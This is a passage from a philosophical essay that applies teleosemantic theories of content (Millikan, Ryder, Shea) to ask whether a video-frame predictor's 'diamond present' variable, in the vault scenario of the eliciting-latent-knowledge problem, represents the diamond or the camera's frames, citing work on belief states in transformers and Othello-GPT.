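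The objection doesn't threaten the claim that an ordinary trained predictor has functions, because it has a history. Dropping history would also make it harder to identify a state's consumer. As a commenter on Demski's post observes, a history shows which consumer a state was optimised for, and without one, many possible consumers might fit the same structure.

### What uses the variable?

Several things in and around the vault's predictor might count as the variable's consumer. Millikan requires a producer and a consumer to be designed to cooperate, by natural selection or by learning. A birdwatcher may learn that a certain bird call means a hawk is near, but the calls didn't develop for birdwatchers, so what birdwatchers need doesn't determine what the calls mean.

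| Candidate | What it receives | Shaped together with the producer? | What its success consists in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers | the variable | yes, by the same gradient steps | giving the output layer what it needs for an accurate forecast |
| Output layer | the later layers' results | yes, by the same gradient steps | a predicted frame that matches the recorded one |
| Loss computation | the predicted and recorded frames | no, engineers fix it in advance | measuring the mismatch correctly |
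| Planner | forecasts | no, if engineers add it after training | actions that achieve a goal, such as keeping the diamond |
| Human operators | forecasts on a screen | no, though they may learn to read them | keeping the diamond |

The later layers are the best candidate for the variable's consumer. They respond to the variable itself, and the two-weight example shows how closely training fits them to whatever produces it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that states selected for guiding behaviour already belong to an organisation that uses them. But a predictor starts with random weights, so at first its later layers have no function for the variable to serve. The producer and consumer acquire their functions during the same training.

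Everything in training depends on the result of the loss computation, which helps give the later layers their function. But the loss computation is not itself a consumer of the variable, because it never receives the variable and works equally well whether the forecast is excellent or terrible.

The planner's and the operators' success depends on the diamond, so if either counted as the consumer, the variable's content might well concern the vault. But both receive forecasts, so at most they consume the variable indirectly, and their failures don't change the predictor. If the planner loses the diamond but the camera records the frames that the predictor forecast, the theft doesn't change any of the predictor's weights. The operators may learn to interpret the forecasts, but this doesn't adapt the predictor to them.

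The philosopher Rosa Cao has argued that a single neuron has access to little beyond the activity of its neighbours, so its signals carry only minimal information about anything further away. Garson and Papineau answer by following the signal to its ultimate consumer. In the rat, this is a motor routine for feeding, which succeeds only if there is something edible in front of the animal. For the predictor's variable, we stop at the edge of the network because the output layer is the last consumer that training shaped. That layer succeeds when its predicted frame matches the camera's.

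## Why does the theory seem to say that the variable represents frames?

The frog's state is about food because food made its consumer succeed. A predictor's later layers succeed when the predicted frame matches the recorded one, so the same procedure seems to give their variable a content about frames. The argument runs as follows:

1. A state represents the condition that explains, in the same way across the bulk of past successes, how its consumer performed its function.
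2. The variable's consumer is the later layers, which performed their function when the predicted frame matched the recorded one.
3. When the variable is on, the network predicts a frame that shows a diamond. A recorded frame that shows a diamond is then enough for a match, whatever has happened to the diamond itself.
4. If one condition is enough for success, and another contributes only by bringing that condition about, then the condition that is enough explains the success.
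5. Therefore, the variable represents that the recorded frame shows a diamond.

Premise 1 is the consumer theory. Premise 2 depends on how far we follow a consumer's effects. For the frog, we follow them as far as nourishment, because nourishment kept frogs alive. For the network in training, we stop at the match between the predicted frame and the actual one, because no later effect of a forecast changes the network's weights.

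The vault world supports premise 3. The thief's picture produces the same frames as the diamond, so training adjusts the weights the same way in both cases.

The conclusion depends on premise 4, which is easy to overlook. In ordinary footage, the diamond is on its pedestal whenever the frames show it there, so both conditions held in most past successes. We therefore need a rule for deciding which condition explains those successes.

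### The frog's case in reverse

For the frog, we held the state fixed and asked what else success depended on. The same test gives the opposite result for the predictor.

| With the state on | Frog | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| The signal without the object | A pellet makes the usual image, and the frog gets no meal | The picture covers the lens, and the frames match |
| The object without the signal | A stray nerve discharge sets off the state, and the frog catches a fly that happens to be there | The lights fail in the vault, and the frames don't match, although the diamond is there |

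The predictor's success depends on frames in the same way that the frog's success depends on flies, even though a frame is a signal rather than an object.

This test also excludes the frames the network has already received. Like the image on the frog's retina, they affect success only by switching the variable on. But the test doesn't exclude the frame the camera is about to record, because the match still depends on that frame once the variable is on.

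The frames reading also satisfies the requirement on the producer. Unlike Peacocke's believers, a predictor has a systematic way of making its variable vary with its later input, because training adjusted its earlier layers to do this. Millikan's answer to Peacocke therefore can't be used to defend the diamond reading.

*ELK Thought Dump*, a commentary on the vault problem, reaches a similar view without teleosemantics. If all we know about a learner is that it predicts its observations well, the obvious definition of truth for it is correct prediction. The commentary accepts predictive accuracy as a standard for choosing hypotheses but calls it solipsistic as a theory of truth, because it leaves no room for truths about people or external objects. The frames reading is less extreme, since it allows that there is a truth about where the diamond is and denies only that the variable represents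 it.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Philosophers who think a state's content depends on how it is produced reject premise 1. Training the network on something other than frames could make premise 2 false by changing what the later layers are for. Adding cameras gives a reason to doubt premise 3, since there may then be no single frame condition that covers every success. The reply that the variable tracks the hidden cause of the frames is an objection to premise 4.

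### Frames that don't exist yet

A frame that the camera hasn't recorded yet can't have switched the variable on, so if a state represents whatever caused it, the variable can't represent future frames. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a more careful causal theory, on which a state represents whatever can cause it when the system is working properly. But future frames can't switch the variable on even when the network is working properly. A causal theorist has to choose among earlier things, such as the diamond, the light from it and the frames so far.

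Theories based on information can more easily allow that the variable represents future frames. On a common definition, one event carries information about another if the second causes it or if the two reliably occur together, and a predictor's variable reliably occurs together with the frames that follow. Dretske's stricter standard requires perfect correlation, which a predictor that is sometimes wrong meets only if we assume background conditions that exclude the situations in which it errs.

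The usual worry about proximal content is that a state represents the system's input, such as the image on a retina, which causes the state. On the frames reading, the proximal content is instead the frames the network is predicting. An argument that perception isn't about its input would not rule out this reading, because it would exclude only the input frames, which the consumer theory had already excluded.

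### A precedent from word vectors

The philosopher Fintan Mallory has worked out a similar case in detail for words. His paper *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, in *Mind & Language*, applies a consumer-based theory to an algorithm that gives each word a list of numbers, called its *embedding*. He introduced the project in a 2023 online talk for Umeå University, where he discussed Word2Vec, one of the first widely used algorithms of this kind.

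Word2Vec moves a small window through a large body of text. In one version, it predicts a missing word from its neighbours, and in another it predicts the neighbours from the word. In the second version, each word *w* has an embedding *v*, and each possible neighbour *c* has a vector *u* of its own. The probability that *c* appears near *w* is

$$P(c \mid w) = \frac{\exp(u_c \cdot v_w)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(u_{c'} \cdot v_w)}.$$

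The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, so a neighbour gets a high probability when its vector points in roughly the same direction as the word's. Practical versions approximate the sum in the denominator. The only input to the calculation is text, and if "barked" often occurs near "dog" in that text, training increases the product of their vectors.

Millikan's procedure is easy to apply here. The output stage uses the embedding of "dog" to predict neighbouring words, and it succeeds when the words it predicts occur. Training adjusted the embedding and the output stage together. The fact that "dog" appears in certain contexts explains the output stage's successes. Dogs matter only because they influenced what people wrote. If everyone had falsely believed that dogs bark and had written the same sentences, training would have produced the same embeddings.

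Mallory's conclusion fits this reasoning. He argues that embeddings are *pushmi-pullyu representations*, Millikan's name for representations that describe and direct at once. A beaver's tail slap, for example, both signals danger and sends other beavers under water. On his view, the descriptive contents of embeddings are facts about the contexts in which words appear. Their directive contents would presumably be something like "predict these neighbours".

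Mallory also argues that embeddings have the kind of systematic structure that Millikan finds in bee dances, because transformations between embeddings correspond to transformations of what they represent. The equation shows how this can work. Take two possible neighbours, *c* and *d*, and add the same list of numbers *δ* to a word's embedding. The logarithm of the odds of *c* against *d* then changes by

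$$(u_c - u_d)\cdot \delta,$$

whichever word we started with. A given change in the embedding always makes the same difference to the predicted contexts, just as turning a bee's dance by a given angle changes the indicated direction in a regular way.

He distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features. The same distinction matters for the predictor, because the variable labelled "diamond present" may be one feature of a much larger pattern of activity. Even if the whole pattern represents what the footage will look like, we would need a further argument to show what that feature represents.

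*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* makes a related argument that the features of pre-trained language models represent statistics about which words occur together. But this kind of reading fits Word2Vec more easily than it fits the frame predictor. Word2Vec's embeddings stay fixed after training, so each one describes a standing regularity in the text, whereas the predictor's variable changes with the footage. Word2Vec also predicts from a few nearby words and doesn't have to store anything about earlier ones. The predictor may have to keep a record that someone removed a diamond a thousand frames ago, and a state that does this starts to look like it is about the diamond.

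### States made of forecasts

So far the frames reading has concerned only a single recorded frame. That is too crude for a network that has to predict what a wipe will reveal, because the next frame may show a diamond whether or not there is one behind the picture.

In *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), Littman, Sutton and Singh describe the state of a system entirely by forecasts. A *test* is a sequence of actions and observations, and its forecast is the probability that those observations would follow if someone took those actions. A *predictive state representation* is a list of forecasts for a few chosen tests, which together determine the forecast for every other test. According to *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021), such a model includes no hidden state.

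One example is a system with five positions in a row. One action, "float", moves it one step left or right at random. The other, "reset", sends it to the right-hand end. The observation is always 0, except that a reset gives a 1 if the system was already at that end. Immediately after one reset, a second reset is certain to give a 1. The probability falls to 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, then gradually approaches 0.2. Two forecasts are enough to keep track of all this: the probability that a reset now would give a 1, and the probability that a reset after one more float would. Someone could use these two numbers to predict the system perfectly without knowing that it has five positions.

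Two tests are also enough for the vault world if the predictor receives advance notice of wipes, as *DriftWorld* receives the robot's proposed actions. The tests are "diamond shown now", with no wipe, and "diamond shown after a wipe".

| Diamond (D) | Picture over lens (S) | Diamond shown now | Diamond shown after a wipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

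The after-wipe forecast equals D in every row. If the network is uncertain, this forecast is the probability that the diamond is there. Suppose the footage has shown a diamond throughout, and one in a hundred vaults with such footage has a picture in front of an empty pedestal. The best forecasts are then 1 for now and 0.99 for after a wipe.

We can therefore say that a variable carrying the after-wipe forecast represents whether the diamond is there, or that it represents what the frames would show after a wipe. Even in the case that originally separated the readings, where the thief left a picture over the lens and the variable is on, it is wrong about both the diamond and the frames that would follow a wipe. The two descriptions would disagree only about a deception that survived a wipe, such as false footage fed in behind the lens.

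### When forecasts determine a fact about the world

The proof that Littman and colleagues give for their main theorem also shows when this agreement is possible. They compare their representation with a model that does have hidden states. For each test, they list the probability that it would succeed from each hidden state. The forecast for the test is the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable each hidden state is given the history. With the vault's four situations in the order of the table, the lists are

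$$u_{\text{now}} = (1,1,1,0), \qquad u_{\text{wipe}} = (1,1,0,0).$$

We can write facts about the vault in the same form. "The diamond is there" is (1,1,0,0), which is identical to the list for the wipe test. In general, the forecasts determine the probability of a fact, whatever the history, if and only if we can make the fact's list by adding up multiples of the tests' lists and of (1,1,1,1). (The last list comes free because probabilities add up to one.)

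No such combination produces (0,1,1,0), the list for "the picture covers the lens." All the available lists have the same number in the first two places, because the camera's recordings can't show whether a picture covers the lens when the real diamond is behind it. A predictor could forecast perfectly without containing any information about the picture in those two situations.

Without wipes, information about whether the diamond is present wouldn't help the predictor either. Only (1,1,1,0) and (1,1,1,1) would remain, and no combination of these gives (1,1,0,0). The network would only have to predict whether frames show a diamond. Whether training gives a network a variable that tracks the diamond therefore depends on whether the diamond ever affects the frames. For text, the corresponding question is when training on next-word prediction selects for representations that track the world,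 which Dalla Riva (2026) studies in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*.

Littman and colleagues proved that any system with a finite number of hidden states has a predictive representation with no more tests than hidden states. So a defender of the frames reading can always restate whatever the network uses to make its forecasts as a list of forecasts. *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (2021) extends the idea by trying to build abstract knowledge of the world from forecasts, including forecasts about other forecasts, though it presents this as a first step.

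But most of the time no wipe follows, so no recorded frame confirms or refutes the after-wipe forecast. If the forecast is still correct on those occasions, something in the vault must make it correct, and the obvious candidate is the diamond on its pedestal. This gives the diamond reading some support.

A defender of the frames reading can answer that the forecast is about how the camera would respond to a wipe, just as calling a glass fragile is about how it would respond to a blow. This is a good answer on the consumer theory, because only past successes determine content, and the after-wipe forecast contributed to successes only when a wipe actually came. Each time, the frame after the wipe was enough for the match, as premise 3 requires.

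### Belief states inside transformers

Experiments have found states of this kind in real networks. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of symbols. Each sequence came from a random process with between three and five hidden states. An observer who knew how the process worked couldn't see its current state, but could assign a probability to each state and update the probabilities after every symbol. This list of probabilities is a *belief state*. Write it as *η*. After a symbol *x*, the new belief state is

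$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where each entry of the table *T* gives the probability that the process, starting in one state, emits *x* and moves to another. The bottom line is the total probability of *x*, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

In one process that Shai and colleagues studied, the belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The researchers fitted a linear readout to the 64 activations in the network's final layer and recovered the same fractal. It emerged gradually during training. It also appeared in data they hadn't used to fit the readout, and it disappeared when they shuffled which belief state went with which input.

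Another process resembles the vault more closely. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't. The first bit doesn't help an observer predict the second, but the observer will need it to predict the third. Similarly, a diamond hidden behind a picture doesn't affect the next frame, but it will affect the frames after a wipe.

This process has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same forecast for the next symbol. If the network stored only that forecast, we would not expect it to represent these states differently. But when Shai and colleagues combined activity from all the layers, the distances between the network's representations corresponded closely to the distances between belief states (*R*² = 0.95) and only weakly to those between next-symbol forecasts (*R*² = 0.31).

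This is good evidence against a crude frames reading, on which a network represents only its next observation, but it doesn't favour the diamond reading over the more exact frames reading. Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same sequences. They say the match arises because each belief state determines a probability for every possible future, and a good predictor has to distinguish any two histories that lead to different futures. On this explanation, the network's activity corresponds to the hidden states because it corresponds to the forecasts.

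A graphics program with three internal states and no diamond could produce the vault's footage, since the two situations with a diamond always look the same. If we trained one network on footage from the vault and another, with the same starting weights, on identical footage from the program, they would end up with identical weights, and any experiment on their activity would give the same results. Their histories would still differ, because only one included a diamond, and a historical theory can take that into account. But if premise 4 is true, the difference doesn't affect content, because the frames explain the successes in both histories.

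Later work describes the same structures sometimes as about the world and sometimes as about the future. Shai and colleagues (2024) described beliefs about "the hidden state of the world". *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers' belief states as encoding "distributions over futures". *What Should Embeddings Embed?* connects the two descriptions by arguing that a network's embeddings encode whatever summary of the past is sufficient for prediction, and by identifying settings in which that summary is a probability distribution over hidden variables.

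The diamond reading might do better if networks gave separate parts of the world separate variables. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether they do. They merged the outputs of five independent processes into a single symbol at each step, so nothing in the data marked the parts. During training, the network's activity settled at about 10 dimensions, the number needed to track each process separately, rather than the 242 needed to track every combination of hidden states. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to interacting agents and reports separate linear representations of the belief state associated with each agent.

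So a predictor could develop a separate variable for the diamond even though no frame is labelled with its hidden parts. But the vault is harder to divide up than five independent processes. Once a frame shows a diamond, D and S are no longer independent, because if the diamond is absent, the picture must be there. Shai and colleagues found that when separate tracking loses information in this way, transformers still begin with separate representations and only gradually add the dimensions they need for accurate prediction.

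Even a cleanly separated variable could represent either the world or the frames. In the 2026 experiments, the network learned a separate variable for each hidden process. But the belief state for each process corresponds one-to-one with a forecast of that process's next output, so each variable could equally be a forecast of what its process contributes to the data.

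## Could the variable be for tracking the hidden cause of the frames?

The frames reading rested on the claim that a recorded frame showing a diamond explains a successful forecast, because the diamond matters only by producing that frame. A defender of the diamond reading can object that the variable responds to past frames, while the forecast succeeds or fails on a future one. Past and future frames resemble each other because the same diamond is in front of the camera both times, not because the past frames cause the future ones. So it seems we must mention the diamond to explain why forecasts based on past frames succeed.

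### A common cause

Suppose for a moment that nobody covers the lens, but the camera is unreliable. Half of all vaults contain a diamond, and each frame shows the truth with probability 0.9, independently of the other frames once we fix whether the diamond is there. If *p* is the probability of a diamond given the footage so far, the best forecast that the next frame will show one is

$$0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8\,p.$$

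Before the first frame, *p* and the forecast are both 0.5. After one frame that shows a diamond, *p* is 0.9 and the forecast is 0.82. After two, *p* is about 0.988 and the forecast is about 0.89. If we knew the diamond was there, the forecast would be 0.9, and the earlier frames would add nothing. Past frames help only because they are evidence about the diamond, so a predictor can lower its loss by combining them into an estimate of whether it is there.

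Whether the explanation must mention the diamond depends on what we are explaining. We need only the forecast and the recorded frame to explain why one forecast matched. But to explain why forecasts based on past frames kept matching, we need to know that past and future frames are correlated because of the diamond.

On the consumer theory, though, this second explanation doesn't give the variable its content. Small, dark, moving things in a pond are often food because most of them are flies, but the frog's state still means "food" and not "fly". Similarly, the diamond explains how the predictor's earlier layers anticipate frames, while the later layers need only the right frame. Millikan requires the producer to have some systematic way of making its states correspond to a condition, but she doesn't include that method in the states' content.

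The objection therefore needs a different theory, on which finding the hidden cause is part of what the variable is for.

### Cells that match one another's inputs

The philosopher Dan Ryder has developed such a theory. In *On thinking of kinds* (2006), he argues that existing theories of content can't explain how a state could represent a kind, such as cats or water. Suppose a brain state survives because it indicates cats. It indicates them through local signs, such as fur or whiskers, and these signs also help to explain why the state was useful. The difficulty is to explain why the state represents cats and not the signs. Ryder reports that Dretske, in correspondence, agreed that his own theory has difficulty with kinds and with anything distal.

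Ryder's answer relies on a hypothesis about how the brain learns, called SINBAD, for "Set of INteracting BAckpropagating Dendrites". It concerns pyramidal cells, which make up 70% to 80% of the neurons in the cerebral cortex. Each has several large branching structures, its principal dendrites, which collect signals from other neurons and pass activity on to the cell body. According to the hypothesis, each dendrite adjusts its connections until it contributes as much as the others do. If a cell has *n* dendrites with activities *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, learning moves each towards the average:

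$$d_i \;\to\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} d_j.$$

A cell with five dendrites stops changing when each of them consistently supplies a fifth of its output.

Different dendrites receive different inputs, so they can match consistently only if their inputs predict one another. In Ryder's example, one dendrite receives signals from a green-ball detector and another from a whistle detector. If a green ball and a whistle happen to coincide, each dendrite supplies 40 units and they match. When the next green ball appears without a whistle, the first supplies 40 units and the second none, and no adjustment will make them match for long. But suppose the first dendrite also receives input from a beak detector, and the second from a feather detector. Beaks and feathers go together, so the dendrites strengthen those connections and weaken the others, and the cell comes to respond to birds.

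Dendrites can also combine their inputs. One dendrite might learn to respond to "a bird or George Washington, but not both", and the other to "round and silvery". These conditions coincide because of American quarters, so the cell comes to respond to quarters.

Ryder calls whatever explains such a pattern a *source of correlation*. Birds are one, because their shared evolutionary history explains why beaks and feathers go together. Water is another, because of its molecular structure, and so are screwdrivers, because of what people make them for. Most of a pyramidal cell's inputs come from other cortical cells, so the connections between cells come to match the relations between sources. A cell tuned to tigers can then respond when only a twitching tail or a footprint is visible.

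### From tuning to content

This explains only what the cells respond to. To explain what they represent, Ryder compares the cortex to an imaginary machine that makes scale models. It takes in an object, makes a mould of it, shrinks the mould and casts a copy. If the object is the aeroplane *Spirit of St. Louis*, the copy is a model of that aeroplane, even if the machine was moving around on its own and nobody planned the model.

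The copy's *template* (the object that went in) and the machine's design determine what the copy represents. The machine copies shapes, so the model represents the aeroplane's shape but not its density, even if the densities happen to correspond. If a piece of the machine falls off and leaves a lump on the model, the model misrepresents the aeroplane.

Ryder argues that evolution favoured the SINBAD mechanism in the cortex because sources of correlation are so useful for prediction. Each source gives a cell many ways to detect the same thing, and each sign the cell learns makes it easier to find others. So pyramidal cells have the general function of corresponding to sources of correlation, and a particular cell has the function of corresponding to the source that explains how its own dendrites came to match each other.

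This allows for misrepresentation. Suppose a cell has been tuning to cats when a dog that looks like a cat activates it. The encounter shifts one dendrite towards dogs and makes the overall match worse, until further encounters with cats restore the match. Cats explain the cell's success at matching, even though the dog also affected it, so the cell represents cats and is in error when a dog activates it.

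The cell's success is entirely internal, since it depends only on whether its dendrites match, not on food or any other reward. But what explains the match is out in the world. In *Models in the Brain*, an outline of a book, Ryder claims that this solves the distality problem. He adds that a model must also have an appropriate use, such as filling in missing information. *Teleosemantics and Swampman*, a talk defending the theory, gives the example of an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. If we turn its Earth to the position the real Earth will have in two months, the gears show us where Venus will be.

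A frame predictor fills in missing information too, and its loss resembles the dendrites' matching rule. Training pushes a prediction computed from earlier frames to match a later frame, and they match because the diamond produced both the earlier frames and the later one. On Ryder's theory, a variable tuned this way should represent the diamond rather than the next frame, because the next frame doesn't explain why earlier frames resemble it. The theory also covers sources close to the sensor. A scratch on the lens marks every frame, so a variable tuned to those marks represents the scratch.

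However, this argument has a gap. Ryder holds that the cortex is built to find sources of correlation in particular, not just any correlation. Gradient descent picks up any correlation that lowers the loss. If the vaults with diamonds in the training footage happen to have red doors, the network can use a red door to predict a diamond, even though nothing connects the two. So even if one of the network's variables tunes to the diamond, it's less clear that training gave the variable the function of doing so. The engineers may have wanted the network to find the objects behind the footage, but then their intentions would supply the function, not the matching rule alone.

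### Do functions do any work here?

Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, argues that Ryder doesn't need functions. If a cell that responds to one kind of thing, K, had started with different random connections, it would have come to respond to another kind, L, and predicted just as well. So the general function of prediction can't explain why the cell represents K and not L. Usher says the cell represents K because it interacted with K while it was learning.

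He is right that the general function doesn't determine whether it is K or L, but that doesn't make the function irrelevant. The object put into the scale-model machine determines which aeroplane the copy is supposed to resemble, while the machine's function explains why the copy is supposed to resemble anything. Similarly, a cell's history determines that it is K, but the design principles determine which parts of that history count. Without them, we couldn't say that the cats were the template and the dog was interference, since the cell interacted with both.

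Usher would distinguish the dog from the cats by statistics instead. On his theory, a state represents whichever of its causes it shares the most *mutual information* with, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. As support, he cites experiments in which some monkey neurons that had responded to pictures of cats came to respond to long-legged animals once the task changed. Usher thinks a historical theory would have to say these neurons still represent cats. But Ryder can agree that their content changed, because cats no longer explain how the neurons' inputs match.

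Dropping functions also brings back the distality problem. Suppose there are 200 vaults. In 100 of them the footage shows a diamond, though in one of these a picture is hiding an empty pedestal. In the other 100 the footage shows an empty pedestal. If the variable is on exactly when the footage shows a diamond, it shares 1 bit of mutual information with the footage and about 0.96 bits with the diamond's presence. The statistical rule then selects the footage, which also causes the variable to switch on. Usher compares only the kinds of thing a network knows about, so he wouldn't include the footage as a candidate. But he would need a reason to exclude it, and Ryder complains that theories based on correlation tend to exclude such candidates only because they sound wrong.

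### Shea's test of unmediated explanation

Shea's more recent theory still relies on functions but gives consumers no special role. He starts with the tasks a system performs. These are outcomes that the system can bring about in varied circumstances and that evolution, learning or the system's own persistence has stabilised. He then asks which correlations between the system's internal states and the world explain how it performs these tasks.

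Shea's example is a toy robot that moves along a line to a charger. One internal quantity correlates with the robot's position and another with the charger's location, and the difference between them sets the robot's speed. The position quantity also correlates with activity in the robot's sensors. Shea calls the role of this correlation *mediated*, because it explains how the robot reaches the charger only if we add that sensor activity correlates with position. The correlation with position needs no such addition, so the quantity represents position.

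On this test, a state *R* represents a condition *C* if the correlation between *R* and *C* helps to explain the system's success without relying on a further correlation between *C* and something else. The robot's state represents something distal because the robot's task is to get somewhere. If a predictor's task is to forecast the next frame, however, its state seems to represent something proximal.

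| What the variable correlates with | What we must add to explain an accurate forecast |
|---|---|
| The frames so far | Earlier frames correlate with the next one |
| The diamond's presence | The diamond's presence correlates with what the camera records next |
| The next frame | Nothing |

Shea also suggests a rough way to check such a result, which is to imagine a correlation being stronger and ask whether the system would succeed more often. When no wipe is due, the variable is on in all 100 vaults whose footage shows a diamond, and all 100 forecasts match. If the variable corresponded perfectly to the diamond, it would be off in the vault with the picture. The network would then forecast an empty pedestal there, and only 99 forecasts would match.

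But this treats the variable as if it alone determined the forecast. Shea's example of a network that sorts objects into two boxes shows why that matters. Units in its middle layer each respond to one particular object, and output units respond to one of two categories. The network could confuse two objects of the same category and still sort them correctly, so a middle unit's correlation with the category would be enough for success. Shea still takes the middle units to represent particular objects, because the network goes from an object's features to the object, and then from the object to its category. An account in terms of only features and categories would leave out the middle step.

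A predictor could work in the same way. Suppose it has one variable for the diamond and another for the picture. Its later layers forecast a diamond if either variable is on, but use only the diamond variable if a wipe is due. The best account of how the network reaches its forecast goes from past frames to the contents of the vault, and from those to the next frame. Neither variable is a forecast of the next frame. The network uses the diamond variable even when no wipe is coming, so calling it a forecast of what a wipe would reveal doesn't fully explain its use. We would have to add that frames after a wipe are related to frames without one because both depend on the diamond.

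On Shea's theory, the answer depends on how the network computes its forecast. If a variable directly determines what the forecast says the next frame will show, it represents the frame. If the network instead combines it with other variables, such as those for the picture or the lighting, it much more plausibly represents the diamond. This doesn't prove that it represents the diamond, since we can still restate everything the network uses as a list of forecasts. But the restatement is a worse explanation, and on Shea's theory that counts against it.

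### Can we describe the task differently?

The diamond would pass Shea's test more easily if the predictor's task were to show what is in the vault. A forecast of a diamond would then fail whenever the pedestal was empty, even if the camera recorded a diamond. People do describe the task of such networks this way, so we need a reason to prefer one description to another.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers a similar choice for language models. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people had heard. A model that continued "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would fail at stating facts but succeed at predicting what people write. Following Shea, Williams identifies the model's task from its training history. When a model learns only to predict the next word, its weights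 change according to which word came next, so its task is to produce probable text. If it is then trained on people's ratings of how truthful its answers are, it can acquire the task of giving true answers.

By this standard, redescribing the predictor's task doesn't change it, because training adjusts the weights in the same way whether a diamond or a picture produced the frames. The owner can *use* the forecasts to find out what is in the vault, but training made the network more useful for that only by making it better at predicting frames.

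### Predictions in the brain

In *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, Pain and Mann (2024) apply Millikan's theory to a system that sounds much like our predictor and conclude that its predictions represent the external world. Their system is the brain as described by *predictive processing*, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. Higher levels of the brain send predictions to lower levels, which send back the *prediction error*, the difference between the predicted and the actual input. The brain can reduce this error by changing its predictions or by acting to make them come true.

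In Millikan's terms, the higher level is the producer of a prediction and the lower level is its consumer. Pain and Mann say that, at a minimum, both have the function of reducing prediction error over the long term. They cite the philosopher Jakob Hohwy's claim that reducing this error is equivalent to increasing the mutual information between the brain's models and the world. So we can also say that the function of these levels is to represent the world accurately.

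Pain and Mann's main example is a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. Its brain predicts the sensations of pressing the lever and reduces the resulting error by moving until those sensations arrive. The rat's success depends on the lever, so the predictions represent the lever. On their view, the brain predicts that the lever is already down, which is false at first.

This account of the rat is convincing, but mainly because the rat presses the lever and gets food. If a trick screen gave the rat the sight and feel of pressing a lever but no food, its habit would fade, however accurate its predictions were. A false scene that yields the right frames does no harm to a predictor with no body. Such a predictor also can't act to make its predictions come true, so it can succeed only by matching its input. Pain and Mann's own diagram fits this result, since its caption relates the prediction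 to the lower level's upcoming sensory input, whereas their discussion of the rat relates it to the lever.

The step from reducing error to representing the world doesn't help, even though it doesn't mention action, because the two don't always coincide. In a vault where nobody ever wipes the lens, a network that tracked whether a diamond is behind the picture would have more information about the world without having less error. Pain and Mann themselves note that reducing error sometimes makes a brain's models less accurate, as in certain illusions. Even if the two always coincided, only one of them might be the function, just as a heart's function is to pump blood and not to make the noise that accompanies the pumping.

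### Structural correspondence

Pain and Mann apply Millikan's theory only to the signals that pass between levels. For the models that generate those signals, they rely on *structural correspondence*, a match between the relations among internal states and the relations among things outside. A map of a university matches the campus in this way if places close together on the map are close together on the ground.

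Such matches are too common to give anything content on their own. Williams explains that a system must also *exploit* the match. Its later processing has to be sensitive to the internal relations, and its success has to depend on how well those relations match the outside structure. Williams discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick that bears on the first of these conditions. They extracted the change that a language model makes to its activity when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and added it while the model was processing other countries. Adding it for "China" led to "Beijing". The change had no effect in 37% of cases, but it worked often enough to suggest that the model uses this relation.

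That doesn't settle whether the relation corresponds to real capitals or to patterns in how people write about them. Williams points out that even a model trained only to predict text might represent the real capitals as an intermediate step. To continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, for example, it could start from the true capital and then adjust its answer. He proposes shifting the model's internal structure towards either the real geography or the statistics of the text, to see which shift makes its predictions of text more accurate.

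We could run the same experiment on a predictor whose camera has a strongly curved lens, so that objects evenly spaced in the room appear unevenly spaced in the frame. If shifting the network's internal layout towards the real spacing makes its predicted frames more accurate, the network is probably computing where objects are in the room and then applying the lens's distortion. If shifting it towards the spacing in the image works better, the network is probably using positions in the image throughout.

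In the vault, the experiment has to change the whole structure at once. Suppose there is a picture over an empty pedestal, and the network's variables wrongly indicate a diamond and no picture. Correcting only the diamond variable spoils the next forecast, because the network then predicts a frame showing an empty pedestal. Correcting both variables keeps that forecast right and improves its forecast of the frames after a wipe. This supports the diamond reading better than strengthening a single correlation did, because the network now forecasts better when its model of the vault is true.

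The exploited match covers only the parts of the vault that can affect the frames. If the diamond is there, correcting the variable for the picture changes nothing. So structural correspondence can make a predictor's states represent the world, but only the differences in it that eventually reach the camera.

### Do networks learn the hidden cause?

Everything so far assumes that a predictor contains a variable for the diamond that its later layers use. The best-known evidence that networks form such variables comes from the board game Othello. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without showing it a board, and it learned to predict legal moves. A probe could recover which pieces were on which squares from the network's activity. When the researchers altered that activity so that the probe would read a different board, the network's predictions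 shifted towards moves legal on that board.

A probe alone couldn't have ruled out that the board information was a mere by-product, but the intervention shows that the network uses it. The Othello experiment still doesn't show whether the variable is about the board or about future moves. The list of moves completely determines the board, so there is no equivalent of a picture over the lens that would let us distinguish the two.

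Later work raises doubts about how far networks organise their predictions around hidden states. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, give a trained network small new tasks and observe how it generalises. They take a proposed set of hidden states, such as positions on an Othello board, and assign each state a label of 0 or 1 at random. They train the network further on a few examples and repeat this with many random labellings. If it relies on the proposed states, then two inputs *x* and *x′* that lead to the same state should receive the same prediction, and inputs that lead to different states should often receive different ones. The two scores are

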